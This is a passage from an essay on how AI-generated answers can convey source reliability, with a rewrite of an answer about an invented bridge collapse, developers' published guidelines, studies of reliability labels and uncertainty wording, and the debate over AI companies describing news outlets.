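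*Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reports on sites of unknown origin that targeted important House races. ChatGPT picked them up, while Google's products avoided promoting them. A system that uses such a site can tell the reader that its owner is unknown, which is a good reason for caution.

### A short answer, before and after

The court's safeguards correspond to a few things that an AI answer can tell its readers.

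| In court | In an AI answer |
|---|---|
| The opponent shows that the declarant had a motive to lie | Name the speaker, and any interest that bears on the claim |
| The opponent shows that the declarant was badly placed to know | Give the date, and whether the speaker saw the event |
| The opponent proves that the declarant contradicted herself | Report contrary evidence, including the speaker's own corrections |
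| The judge limits what the jury may use a remark for | Write "the operator blames a lorry" and not "a lorry was to blame" |
| A party with the burden of proof has no evidence on a point | Tell the reader that the search found no good source |

Take the invented bridge collapse, where weighing the six sources made the crack the probable cause. A typical answer might link to the news report and the sensor company's page:

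> The bridge collapsed because of a crack in one of its supports. The operator knew about the crack for weeks but failed to repair it.

A better answer would be:

> A crack in an eastern support probably caused the collapse, but I found no report from investigators. The operator's inspection log recorded the crack three weeks earlier, and the operator has since admitted postponing the repair. Within a minute of the collapse, someone who says they were watching posted that the east end fell first and that there was little traffic on the bridge. The operator, which may have to pay damages, blames an overloaded lorry.

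The changes are as follows:

- **"Probably" makes the conclusion as uncertain as the evidence.** The first sentence has no link, because no source established the cause and the system worked it out from several.
- **The answer admits what is missing.** A reader who learns that investigators have not reported yet knows that the answer could change, and what to look for.
- **The log replaces the news report.** The reader gets the original document and its date instead of an unnamed official who may only have read it.
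- **"Admitted postponing" replaces "failed to repair".** The operator conceded a delay, and "failed" adds a judgement that the answer hasn't supported. If the answer quoted the admission, the words would have to be exact and the quotation long enough not to mislead.
- **The eyewitness becomes someone who claims to be one.** "Within a minute" gives the reader the timing, and "who says they were watching" leaves open whether the person was there.
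- **The operator's explanation appears, next to its motive for giving it.** The damages are a specific reason to discount this claim, of the kind that seemed to help mock jurors.
- **The sensor company disappears.** Its page had a likelihood ratio of 1, so citing it would add nothing but length.

No experiment has tested this particular rewrite on readers.

### What developers' guidelines ask for

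The leading developers' published guidelines support most of these practices in general terms. OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, says they should express uncertainty when it matters to the user. The 2025 versions rank outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. On disputed topics, the model should describe the significant views fairly and in proportion to the evidence, and make clear which claims lack support.

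Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Claude should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. It should also be sceptical of content from low-quality or unreliable websites, but trust a well-established software tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault.

A model could follow these principles and still cite The Alaska Independent without comment because it misclassified the site as a local newspaper. To avoid this, the system would have to look up who publishes an unfamiliar site before relying on it. OpenAI's ranking is also a useful warning against too much caution, because readers can't tell a well-supported claim from a doubtful one if an answer hedges both equally.

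### Longer answers and ignored labels

The most important additions can be short, which addresses the objection that they make answers longer and that readers will skip them anyway. The better answer about the bridge has 70 words and the original has 25, but the better answer's first and last sentences total only 29 words and already correct the worst faults, the false certainty and the missing dispute. The rest could go in a second paragraph for readers who want it. Many answers need no additions. People can use a museum's opening hours without knowing who owns it, so a system should mention an interest only where it could plausibly have affected the claim.

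There is good evidence that people ignore some labels. In a 2022 study, Kevin Aslett and colleagues randomly assigned people to install NewsGuard's extension, which put coloured reliability icons beside links in search results and social media feeds. After three weeks, the researchers found no average change in how much news people read from low-quality sources, and no improvement in beliefs about popular false claims. The people who had read the most misinformation did show signs of a benefit.

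Wording inside an answer may work better than an icon next to it. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "it's not clear, but" had weaker effects. The study was about uncertainty, not sources' motives, so developers would need to test the two separately. In a simple test, they could show different versions of an answer to different users and then ask how likely they think the claim is.

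### Whether an AI company should rate the press

A more serious objection is that a few technology companies should not decide which newspapers are credible. They have commercial and political interests, and some have licensing deals with publishers or are fighting others in court. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) adds that left and right in the United States increasingly disagree about basic facts, so no chatbot can be neutral enough to satisfy everyone.

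The objection is strongest against grades. If a system calls a newspaper "unreliable", readers have to take the company's word for it, and the newspaper can't easily refute it. But "One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, is behind this site" is a factual claim that readers can check and the publisher can correct. Similarly, Rule 806 lets a lawyer prove that Susan has a grudge but leaves the jury to decide how much weight to give her remark.

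An AI company that refuses to describe sources still isn't neutral, because its system chooses a handful of pages from thousands. That choice affects publishers more than a clause about a source's ownership would, and the clause at least lets readers see part of the judgement.

A factual description of a source can still mislead. In April 2023 Twitter labelled NPR, the US public radio network, "state-affiliated media", a term it had used for Russian and Chinese state outlets. It then changed the label to "government-funded", and NPR stopped posting on the site. NPR received about 1% of its budget directly from the federal government, so the second label had some basis, but it still gave a false impression of who controlled NPR's reporting.

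A developer can reduce this danger by publishing its criteria, applying them equally to every outlet, and giving publishers a way to dispute a description. The same criteria still won't produce equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning descriptions. In NewsGuard's audit, left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%, a difference NewsGuard linked to the progressive networks publishing much more often. A system that disclosed every partisan owner would therefore have described a source as left-leaning in about three times as many answers as it described one as right-leaning, and some users would have called that bias. Outside researchers could check the complaint by testing whether the system discloses left-leaning owners as reliably as right-leaning ones when it cites their sites.
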